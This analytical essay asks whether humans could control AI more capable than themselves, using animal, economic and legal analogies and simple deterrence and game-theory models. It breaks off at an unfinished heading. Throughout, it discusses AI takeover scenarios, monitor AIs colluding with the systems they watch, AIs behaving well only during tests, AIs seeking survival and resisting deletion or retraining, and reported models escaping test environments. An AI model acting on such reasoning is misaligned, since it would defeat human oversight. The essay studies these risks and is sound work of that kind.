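# Can the weaker control the stronger? Evidence from animals, institutions and AI experiments

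## What it means for a weaker party to control a stronger one

People who study the risks of advanced AI want to know whether humans could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. No machine yet outperforms people in all areas, so much of the argument relies on analogies with animals, families, armies and governments. The best-known analogy comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who has warned about AI since leaving Google in 2023. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he said that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

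If Hinton is right, a baby's control over its mother is the only precedent for people who expect AI to overtake them. It is awkward to copy because evolution gave the baby that control, as Hinton said in a December 2024 version of the remark that ZME Science quotes. He also expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that people will not keep such systems in check by outthinking them. He therefore proposes that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. Critics doubt that the baby is the only precedent, and point to states and corporations that individuals restrain. Whether any such case helps depends on what "stronger" and "controlled" mean in it, and on what restrained the stronger party.

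### Four kinds of strength

One party can exceed another in force, intelligence, information or numbers. A horse has more force than its rider. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees. A mechanic who has seen the inside of a car's gearbox has more information about it than the car's owner. A football crowd outnumbers the stewards.

Economists call the car's owner a principal and the mechanic an agent. The principal delegates a task to the agent, who usually has better information. AI researchers also use "agent" to mean a system that uses a model of the world to pursue objectives. Such a system may or may not serve a principal.

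Two parties can rank differently on different scales, so "weaker" needs a definition. The weaker party is the one with less of the capability that decides a conflict between them, and the capability gap is how much more of it the other party has. A horse has more force than its rider, but bits, fences, training and selective breeding determine who goes where, and all of these come from human intelligence. The horse is therefore the weaker party. Riding gives little evidence about whether humans could control a more intelligent AI, because humans would then be in the horse's position.

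Intelligence leads to power less directly than it may seem. A common argument holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, and that they should therefore hesitate before building something cleverer than themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power has come from groups that inherit a culture and a technology, so it has depended on numbers and accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. This offers little reassurance about AI, because software is far easier to copy than a brain, and an AI that led in intelligence could soon lead in numbers too.

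A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual ability. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines it as an AI far better than any human expert at any cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes tic-tac-toe. Hinton told The Guardian that the word means "smarter than people" and that calling today's AI superintelligent does not make it so, in an interview summarised in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

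Current AI systems surpass their overseers in some ways but not others. They can answer questions on more subjects than any one person could, but they sometimes make things up. Egan reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked into other systems. AI systems do not yet outperform people at practically every intellectual task. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton, speaking in October 2026, thought this much more than possible within the next decade.

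### Directing, being unharmed and being looked after

The debate confuses three outcomes. In the first, the weaker party has the power to decide what the stronger one does, which is control in the strict sense. In the second, the stronger party merely leaves the weaker one unharmed, perhaps out of indifference, as commuters leave the sparrows in a railway station alone. In the third, the stronger party looks after the weaker one because it values the weaker party's welfare for its own sake.

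Care and control can easily exist without each other. A mother who has her baby vaccinated is caring for it while overriding its protests. The baby's cry can determine when she gets up at night, but not where the family lives or what she does for a living. So the mother in Hinton's example cares a great deal for her baby, but the baby controls only a small part of what she does. A blackmailer, by contrast, controls a richer and better-connected victim who would be glad if he died.

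In an interview published in The Spectator Australia, Hinton raises Covid as a possible example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, then rejects it. The virus harms people, he says, but it makes no decisions about what should happen and is "not in charge". The ability to harm a stronger party becomes control only when the weaker party can make the harm depend on how the stronger one behaves, which a virus cannot do.

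The difference between being unharmed and keeping the final say matters for AI. Carlsmith uses "loss of control" to mean a scenario in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. He allows that even without such a loss of control, power might rest with AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control, and that people might hand power over voluntarily. Someone who wants only to be unharmed could accept such a future, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to keep the final say.

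An AI system is aligned if its aims fit what its developers or users want, which is different from being under their control. An aligned AI might do everything people hoped for yet leave them no way to stop it if they changed their minds. Developers who restrict what a misaligned AI can do have some control over it.

### Limiting options and shaping motives

In an essay of February 2025 Carlsmith sorts safety measures by what they act on. Option control shapes what an AI is able to do, and what will follow if it does it. Motivation control shapes which of its options it wants to take. (In an online comment Carlsmith calls the first simply "control" and the second "alignment", a narrower use of "control" than the one above, which covers both.)

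He thinks that writers on AI safety focus too much on two extremes: an AI so good that people could trust it with any amount of power, and constraints so strong that the AI's motives do not matter. Ordinary life relies on neither. Societies make crime difficult and unlikely to succeed, parents teach their children that it is wrong, and both affect the crime rate.

His framework compares an agent's best forbidden option with its best permitted one. The forbidden option has a pay-out if it works, a path the agent must take to get there, and an outcome if it fails. Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking into its payment system. She has to weigh the money, the break-in itself, the prospect of getting caught, and the job she already has. An inequality makes the comparison compact. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $G$ the value she puts on the gain,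 $L$ the value she puts on failure (normally negative), $c$ how much she minds the steps along the way, and $H$ the value of staying honest. Stealing makes sense to her when

$$pG + (1-p)L - c > H$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $G$ is 100, $L$ is −100, $c$ is 10 and $H$ is 20. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the left side is −10, which is less than $H$, so she stays honest. At 99 per cent it is 88, so she steals. Her choice switches at 65 per cent, without any change in her character.

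A very large gap in power therefore weakens the usual tools of control. Much of the older literature on AI risk describes an AI with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, its chance of success, $p$, would be close to 1, and fear of failure would no longer deter it. Its scruples would also restrain it less, because it could probably find a route they don't rule out. The inequality then reduces to $G > H$, which means the AI needs only to see some advantage in having taken over.

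Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if progress were very fast. He doesn't think it's obvious, because many somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, some of them working on security and monitoring. He also suspects that a list of scruples (against lying, hacking, manipulating people, taking over at all) might block most routes after all, though this depends mostly on whether developers could instil them reliably.

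### Six means of restraint

Six mechanisms recur in the cases people offer as precedents. The right-hand column shows which part of the inequality each one mainly affects.

| Means | What restrains the stronger party | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Care | It values the weaker party's welfare for its own sake | Changes motives: harm costs more ($c$), and the permitted option is worth more ($H$) |
| Mutual dependence | Each side would lose something it cannot cheaply replace if the other were gone | Lowers the gain ($G$) |
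| Punishment | The weaker party, or someone acting for it, imposes a cost after misbehaviour | Makes failure worse ($L$) |
| Coalition | Several weaker parties act together against it | Lowers the chance of success ($p$) |
| Containment | Barriers limit what it can reach, whatever it wants | Lowers the chance of success ($p$) |
| Supervision | The weaker party judges its work and corrects it, including by training | Lowers $p$ by catching misbehaviour; training can also change motives |

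Real arrangements mix these, which can make it hard to tell which part matters. The employee in Carlsmith's example may be fond of her colleagues, need the salary, fear prison and lack the password. If she has never stolen anything, her manager cannot tell from her record alone which of the four kept her from stealing, and a manager who guesses wrong may remove the one that did.

The six also do not carry over to AI equally well. Carlsmith notes that societies punish crime, but urges extreme wariness about using punishment as a safety tool with AIs. He also raises an ethical worry about all of these tools, since the AIs' interests might count morally.

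### How to test an analogy

To test whether an analogy transfers to advanced AI, we need to find what made the original case safe and check whether the same cause would be present with AI. Other similarities between the two cases don't matter.

Another of Carlsmith's everyday examples is a person who could perhaps rob the local drug store and get away with it. A frail pharmacist works unharmed among much stronger customers because the police are stronger than any robber, most customers were brought up not to rob, and a robber would have a fair chance of failing. A superintelligent AI would face no stronger police force unless other AIs formed one, and its "upbringing" would be a training process whose results people find hard to check.

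The same test applies to pessimistic analogies. Chimpanzees lost out to humans, but as Carlsmith points out, they did not intentionally steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people can steer many aspects of how they build AI. Five questions help identify such differences.

1. Who put the restraint in place? Evolution gave mothers their response to crying over a very long time, and no baby had to design it. With AI the weaker party has to install the restraint itself. People have a say that the chimpanzees never had, though whether their say is enough to get the results they want is, as Carlsmith adds, a substantially further question.

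2. Can the stronger party replace what the weaker one supplies? Mutual dependence lasts only as long as the answer is no. People may change that answer by their own choices, since each function they hand to AI is one for which it needs them less. Carlsmith observes that rogue behaviour becomes easier for AIs that already do most of a laboratory's security work, or run the police and the military.

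3. Can the weaker party see misbehaviour? Punishment and supervision both fail if it cannot. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but in Carlsmith's comparison it is not *trying* to spread or to resist the clean-up, whereas a power-seeking agent would be trying to undermine people's efforts to stop it. Hiding what it does would be one obvious way. Hinton speaks of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests: an AI that recognises a test may behave well for the length of the test. He also warns that it will become harder to know what AI systems are doing internally, especially if they move towards languages that people cannot understand, ABC Color reports.

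4. Are the stronger agents divided? A weaker party can sometimes survive by setting strong ones against each other, and developers already think of using one AI to watch another. Carlsmith describes two ways for this to go wrong. The watching AI may collude with the one it watches and approve behaviour it recognises as dangerous. Or there may be no collusion at all: one company's AI goes rogue, people turn to a second company's AI for help, and that one goes rogue for reasons of its own. Collusion does need explaining, because AIs with different aims would have to share the proceeds, and some might do better by a deal with humans. But copies of one model are likely to want similar things, and even models from different companies may share faults if their developers train them in similar ways.

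5. Does the restraint survive a growing gap, and a stronger party able to alter itself? Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, which is manageable now and will not stay the same size. His own favourite case is exposed here, as he concedes in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*: mother and baby are much closer in intelligence than people and future AI would be. Self-alteration is a separate difficulty. A mother who is sick of the crying cannot reach into her brain and delete the instinct that gets her out of bed, and an AI with access to its own code might be able to do the equivalent.

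## Formal models of punishment, dependence and delegated authority

Two of those five questions can be written as short inequalities involving gains and losses. They are whether the weaker party can see misbehaviour and whether the stronger party can replace what the weaker one supplies. The inequalities are crude and most of the numbers below are invented, but they help show which quantity changes as the stronger party grows more capable, and how far it can change before the restraint fails.

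### Punishment

A shop owner employs a manager who knows the accounts far better than she does. He is the stronger party in information. Let $g$ be what he gains by stealing, $p$ the chance that she detects the theft, and $L$ what he loses if she does. (In the inequality about the employee and the payment system, $p$ was the chance of success. Here it is the chance of detection, and $L$ is a positive number.) The threat deters him if

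$$p \times L \ge g$$

Suppose an employee could steal £10,000 ($g$), and detection would cost him £40,000 in fines and lost salary ($L$). If the probability of detection ($p$) is 0.3, his expected loss is £12,000, which is more than he would gain, so he stays honest. If he learns to doctor the books and $p$ falls to 0.15, his expected loss is £6,000 and he steals. The threat stops deterring him when $p$ falls below 0.25.

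The owner could try to make up for poor detection with harsher penalties. At $p = 0.15$ she would need an $L$ of about 67, and at $p = 0.01$ an $L$ of 1,000, which is probably more than the manager has to lose. A party that is also stronger in force can reduce $L$ by making the penalty hard to impose, and a more capable one will usually find more worth taking, which raises $g$. So growing capability tends to lower $p$ and $L$ and raise $g$, all of which weaken deterrence. Punishment can also be difficult to carry out when it requires many people to act together, as when citizens punish a ruler.

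Even perfect detection may not be enough, because $L$ is the difference between what happens to the party after misbehaving and what would have happened otherwise. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this difference may be close to zero for an AI with its own aims. Software companies routinely replace old products with better ones, so such an AI would expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it anyway. They cite the economist George Stigler's point that capital punishment leaves no room for further deterrence. Suppose an AI values staying in operation at 40. If its owner will delete it only for misbehaving, $L$ is 40. If the owner will delete it next month whatever it does, $L$ is roughly zero, and no value of $p$ can deter it.

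### Dependence

A warlord buys his soldiers' boots from a village that he is strong enough to loot easily. Let $b$ be what he gains each round (say, each year) from trading with the village, $S$ what he could seize by looting it once, and $r$ what he would then get each round from the next-best supplier. The discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, is the value to him now of one unit that arrives a round later.

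Trading for ever is worth $b + db + d^2b + \dots$, which adds up to $b/(1-d)$. Looting is worth $S + r/(1-d)$. He leaves the village alone if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

$$\frac{b-r}{1-d} \ge S$$

Take $b = 5$, $d = 0.9$ and $S = 30$. If the only other boots are poor and $r = 1$, the left side is 40 and the village is safe. If a boot factory opens in his capital and $r$ rises to 4, the left side falls to 10 and he loots the village. The switch comes at $r = 2$, when the substitute is worth only two-fifths of what the village supplies.

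With AI, $r$ is the main quantity to track because it rises with every task that AI takes over from people. $S$ probably rises too, because it is what the stronger party keeps after subtracting its losses from the fight, and a more capable party loses less.

A lower discount factor can also lead him to loot. Suppose the substitute is still poor ($r = 1$), but each round there is a one-in-ten chance that the villagers will leave and he will have to rely on the substitute anyway. His effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, the left side is about 21, and he loots. An AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would similarly have little future cooperation to lose.

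### Comparative advantage and its limit

Some people hope that dependence will last because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. The gain depends on what each gives up to do a task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty and is $200 better off.

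Alice would pay at most her hourly rate multiplied by the time the tax return would take her. If her rate rises tenfold, Betty's work becomes ten times as valuable to her. If she instead gets ten times faster at tax returns, she will pay at most $50, which may not be enough for Betty to live on. Salib and Goldstein stress the first effect, and expect a more powerful AI to generally gain more from hiring people. But a more capable AI would get faster at both kinds of work, and the principle does not determine which effect would be larger.

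Comparative advantage also leaves out the possibility of theft. It shows that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side does better by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. A smallholder can sell eggs to a mining company at a profit for years and still lose his farm when the company finds copper under it, unless someone stronger than the company enforces his title to the land.

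The result is the same for energy. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day to stay alive and maintains servers, a job that would take an AI 2 units a day. The AI saves at most 2 units a day by hiring the person, but gains 10 by seizing the person's energy and doing the job itself. In the dependence condition, $b$ is 2 and $r$ is 10, so the left side is negative and cooperation isn't worthwhile for the AI, however patient it is.

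Salib and Goldstein accept this. An AI short of energy, they write, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Their hope rests on an AI that is short of something people don't need, such as specialised chips. It could then pay people in energy or vaccine formulas to do work that would otherwise use up computing time. They suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and so remove the energy shortage itself. That's possible, but then human safety depends on which resource happens to run short, and the humans may not get to choose. (Whether trade can survive a much wider gap, like the one between people and ants, is a further question.)

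### Rights that would turn conflict into trade

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose to protect people by giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies have. They are mainly concerned with AIs of "moderate power", which are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to defeat humanity without significant losses. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so a company that deletes or retrains an AI is attacking it. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

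| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does: it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other is hostile. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs reflect the assumptions that attacking is better than being attacked and that fighting destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

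In the model, a law against deleting AIs can produce peace, but the peace is fragile. The law transfers 1,500 from humans to an AI that submits to their demands, so that the AI gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and the humans still do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, the humans would still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, and 3,999 could not cover both. Humans also give something up every time they obey the law, so an AI would have reason to expect them to repeal it, especially if they could see the AI growing stronger and wanted to strike while they still could.

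They therefore turn to the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each side earns 3 from a completed bargain, so after 1,667 bargains each has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

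This arithmetic overstates the case for peace. In the model, an attack at any point fixes the attacker's total at 5,000, so an AI that attacked after 1,000 bargains would lose the 3,000 it had already earned. A real attacker would presumably keep its savings and compare 5,000 with the value of future trade alone. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds. Under the dependence condition, more rounds may not be enough. With $b = 3$, $S = 5{,}000$ and $r = 0$, trade beats attacking only if $d$ is at least 0.9994, and at $d = 0.9$ an endless series of bargains is worth only 30.

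That requirement is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With one bargain a day, an AI would have to value a payment due in a year at about 80 per cent of the same payment today, which seems easy, but with one bargain a year it would need almost unlimited patience. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of agreements, which helps their case. Setting $r$ at zero also helps, but is harder to defend, because an AI that had seized the world's computers could go on using them.

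Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the rights are in place, because a side that expects the other to strike still does better to strike as well. The rights make peace possible, but both sides still have to expect it. The two authors would therefore rather grant rights early, to AIs that people could still dominate, because giving up an advantage is a believable sign of peaceful intentions. They also cite evidence that trade and peace go together. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade have less conflict between the two groups today. But this evidence comes from dealings between groups of people, neither of which could make the other obsolete in a few years.

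### Objections and later replies

The most serious objection to AI property rights is that property makes AIs richer and therefore more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to a weak AI, and none to one that could already defeat humanity easily ("We are dead either way"). An AI of intermediate strength would attack at once if it had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They admit that delay could leave humans worse off, because the AI might use the peace to become unbeatable, whereas humans might have won an earlier fight.

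The reply depends heavily on the premise that conflict is practically certain without rights. Someone who thinks people have a fair chance of controlling such an AI through supervision and containment should be more worried about granting it rights, since rights could then help cause a defeat that would not otherwise have happened.

To limit the danger, they would deny AIs any right to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. An AI that owns something can also be fined, so $L$ is no longer zero and punishment starts to work again. They also suggest giving humans an off-switch, which could make an attack risky without being fully reliable, and a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

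The argument for a peaceful bargain between humans and an AI relies on the fact that war destroys resources. In one illustration, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40 per cent from a war and should prefer any peace that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning were 90 per cent and the war destroyed only 10 per cent, the AI would expect 81 per cent from fighting and humans 9. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but humans would get only between 9 and 19 per cent. As the AI's advantage grows further, the human share approaches zero.

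Other critics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, worry that rights would make it unlawful to shut down a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026) respond in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law lets a state dissolve a company at its discretion, so an AI with only a company's rights could not object to being dissolved. An AI that the law recognised as a natural person, with a right to go on existing, would be a harder case. Even then, they argue, courts could allow a switch that suspends the system and stores its weights (the numbers it has learned in training) and its current state, much as they allow quarantine and pre-trial detention. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

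They also disagree with Salib and Goldstein about which rights would bring peace. In a companion paper, they argue that when survival is at stake, only rights that a state cannot revoke may reliably produce cooperation. This fits the dependence condition, because an AI that the state could dissolve at any time would have a low $d$. But Salib and Goldstein's objection still applies: the AI has to believe that people will keep a promise even when keeping it harms their interests. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) had already suggested that a stable legal status might give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate. None of this shows that the switch would work on a much more capable AI that resisted it, though Alexander and Simon reasonably observe that a cooperative system is easier to switch off than one that resists.

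*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computers they run on, under an agreement called a Synthetic Social Contract. One objection is that a superintelligence might sign while it was vulnerable and leave once it was not. The paper replies that there will be several such systems, and that each will want the contract as protection against the others. That would give AIs a reason to keep a contract among themselves, but they would need a further reason to keep humans in it.

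### Formal and real authority

These proposals leave humans in charge of the courts and the switches, but a person can have the right to decide and still have little control over the decision. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

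In their model a principal has to choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would be disastrous for her. Let $B$ be her profit from the project that suits her best, $E$ the chance that she finds out what the projects are worth, and $e$ the chance that her agent does. The agent has a favourite of his own, which on average gives her a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$. This fraction measures how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

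$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The first term covers cases where the principal is informed and picks her favourite. The second covers cases where only the agent is informed. She knows that he proposes what suits him, but his proposal is still worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. If she refuses it she gets nothing, and if she picks at random she might get the disastrous option. She therefore approves his proposal, which gives him real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

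Suppose $B$ is 100, $\alpha$ is 0.6, $e$ is 0.9 and $E$ is 0.5. The principal makes the choice herself 50 per cent of the time, the agent gets his way 45 per cent of the time, and her expected profit is 77. If a more capable agent takes over and his work is much harder to follow, $e$ might rise to 0.99 and $E$ fall to 0.05. The agent then gets his way 94 per cent of the time, although the principal's formal powers have not changed, and her expected profit falls to about 61. If this agent also finds projects worth twice as much, her expected profit rises to about 123, and she may be content to have lost control.

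Principals sometimes accept this deliberately. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent shows less initiative if he expects his principal to overrule him, and that, in a sense, the best-designed organisations always overload their managers. Urgent decisions have a similar effect because they leave the principal little time to investigate. A company that uses AI to work faster would face both pressures.

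As $E$ approaches zero, the principal's safety comes to depend on $\alpha$, which for an AI is roughly its alignment. Aghion and Tirole assume that $\alpha$ is positive. If the agent's favourite project would do her serious harm on average, she should reject everything he proposes, even though she loses the benefit of his work. A principal who cannot tell whether $\alpha$ is positive does not know whether to accept the agent's proposals or reject them all.

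The principal benefits if she can check what the agent tells her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which she can verify at once when he supplies it, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. AI researchers who work on "scalable oversight", meaning methods meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger AI's work, are trying to turn soft information into hard information. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the agent obeys when the principal overrules him, but an AI with the power to refuse might not.

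### An AI with its own control problem

An AI that delegated work to a stronger AI would also be a principal, and might have the same trouble. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses this idea to argue that an AI might choose to stay weak. His example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, placed in a "jungle" economy where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no strength. If each increase in strength brought in more resources than it used, an AI that could strengthen itself would keep doing so until it had overtaken every human and seized everything.

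Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI has to decide whether to switch on such a specialist. By Gans's definition, it faces a control problem if the new AI has different interests, is stronger than its maker, and wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker hold between them. The specialist meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, and there would be no paperclips. The paperclip AI prefers some paperclips to none, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It can still use research AIs, which have no power to seize anything, and it gets its materials by trade. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would leave people no worse off.

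The AI here holds back because it cannot trust its successor, not because the weaker party restrains it. Whether it holds back therefore depends on how well it can give a successor the right goals. Gans considers whether a superintelligent maker could instruct the specialist to hand over what it seized. He thinks the specialist might never be certain that its job was finished, and so might go on gathering power. But making a successor safe is an intellectual task, and a much more capable AI might manage it where people have not, which would remove the restraint when people most needed it.

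Gans also says that the takeover would still occur in his model if an AI could improve itself directly and keep its original goals, without creating a separate successor. He says that his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible. He suggests that his result may fit with proposals to stop AIs from owning property, since control of resources is what matters in his model. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, want the law to let AIs own property.

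His paperclip AI also has no rivals. Human developers already face the control problem he describes, but they keep building more capable systems, knowing that their competitors are doing the same. An AI that expected a rival to switch on a power-seeking successor might, for the same reason, switch on its own first.

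## Thought experiments about very wide gaps

Salib and Goldstein's bargains are between parties who can sue each other. A bargain, or any kind of control, is harder to imagine across a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants. Nobody can test a gap that wide with AI yet, so writers have invented stories about it.

A thought experiment can show that a plan contradicts itself or leaves out a step. For example, nobody needs to buy a safe to see that locking its only key inside would leave no way to unlock it. But a thought experiment can't show how likely an outcome is, because its author chooses what happens and can describe AI wiping out humanity about as easily as AI being harmless.

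### Sparrows and gorillas

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom tells a fable about some sparrows who want to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. One of them suggests learning how to tame owls first. Most of the others think finding an owl will be hard enough, and set off to look for one. The few who stay behind to work on taming soon find it difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends.

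The flaw in the sparrows' plan is that they may get their owl before they know how to control it. Readers expect the owl to eat the sparrows because they know what owls eat, but the fable itself gives no evidence about whether it will. An AI has no natural diet, so anyone who thinks it would harm people has to explain why.

The "gorilla problem", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made well known, starts from a real case. About ten million years ago, as Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas happened to give rise to the human line too, and humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell writes that chimpanzees and other species survive only because humans allow it, and that humans have already wiped out many others. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022)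 argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are. He doesn't think this is hopeless. He blames the problem on giving machines a fixed objective, and proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want.

Carlsmith questions whether greater intelligence brings greater power, partly because humans owe so much of their power to shared knowledge. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, agrees and infers that an AI slightly smarter than one person would not automatically outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

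This is a good objection to the idea that a single, slightly superhuman AI would quickly take over. It is weaker if many AIs share what they learn, and Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A more hopeful argument, based on many species rather than gorillas alone, is that relations between unequal species mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Humans could wipe out bees but need them to pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but it is easier for a swimmer to move down the beach than to exterminate jellyfish. Most people never think about plankton. If bees had worried about the rise of humans in 10,000 BC, they would have been right to see some risk but would have exaggerated it.

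The argument then extends to AI. Greater capability makes it easier to exterminate a rival, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. Unless there is reason to think that extermination will get easier more quickly than avoidance or cooperation, the proportions of these outcomes should stay about the same and catastrophe should stay rare.

Species pairs are a poor sample for judging how people would fare alongside a much stronger AI. Suppose that humans share the planet with 1,000 species, and that 950 of them have nothing humans want. Humans leave those alone and drive 30 of the other 50 to extinction. The extinction rate is 3 per cent overall, but 60 per cent among the species that have something humans want. People use land, electricity and computers, all of which an AI might want, so their position would probably resemble that of the 50.

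The argument also relies on a low standard for success. Humans kill mosquitoes in enormous numbers, but the relationship counts as stable because mosquitoes as a group survive. By that standard, an AI that killed most people and left the rest alone would not have caused a catastrophe.

A stronger party can destroy a weaker one through indifference. Loggers who clear a rainforest usually don't wish its beetles any harm, and may not know they are there, but the beetles die anyway. An AI that wanted only to master the game of Go might leave people alone, but one that wanted to make the Earth a perfect sphere for an astrophysics experiment would kill them without wishing them any harm. Whether indifference is safe depends on what the stronger party wants and how much of the world it needs to get it.

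The losses from avoiding a weaker party and from attacking it also need not shrink in proportion as capability grows. Suppose swimmers lose 5 units a year by avoiding jellyfish and would lose 100 units once by exterminating them. Extermination would make up for its losses after 20 years. If new technology divided both losses by ten, it would still take 20 years, as the hopeful argument assumes. But part of the loss from attacking a weaker party is the damage it does in return, and this shrinks as the gap widens. If the loss from extermination fell to 2 units while the loss from avoidance fell to 0.5 units a year, extermination would make up for its losses in four years.

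Leaving another species alone also means giving up the land and energy it uses, and a more capable party can usually do more with those resources. It can also reach more species. Dodos were in no danger from people until people had ships that could get to Mauritius.

The stronger side's greater capability sometimes helps the weaker side. Now that people understand pollination, they have a reason to protect bees. It's therefore hard to say which way the proportions would move overall, but we can't assume they would stay the same. Bees also have no say in what humans do. Like the village that makes the warlord's boots, they are safe only while their work is expensive to replace.

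### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, mending small cracks, spying on people or chasing pests off crops, and that nobody can get this work out of them by force. Grace is responding to a common reason for doubting that AI would trade with humans, which is that humans don't trade with ants. People who give this reason usually mean that ants have nothing to offer and that anyone who wanted what they had could take it, which Grace thinks is broadly wrong.

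She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs about $3, or perhaps $5 with a little extra to tempt them away from foraging. A colony can carry off about 70 grams a day, judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, and that is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

Grace argues that a deal with ants fails because people can't tell them what they want or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and the memory to keep a commitment for five minutes. AI can talk to people, so communication would not be the obstacle. An AI might have many concepts that no human could grasp, but Grace replies that trade needs very few. Even being able to tell an ant "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

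However, ants who accepted that offer would survive but lose their home. Communication makes a bargain possible, but the bargain may still be a bad one. Communication also makes forced labour possible. People can neither hire nor enslave ants, because ants don't understand orders. Humans understand both orders and threats, so an AI that wanted human labour could try to take it by force.

AI might not want human labour for long, either. Grace accepts that people will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, although she thinks humans may keep some niche uses for a while. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for theft. But her argument gives people a reason to hope that they won't become useless as soon as AI overtakes them.

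### Ants who give the orders

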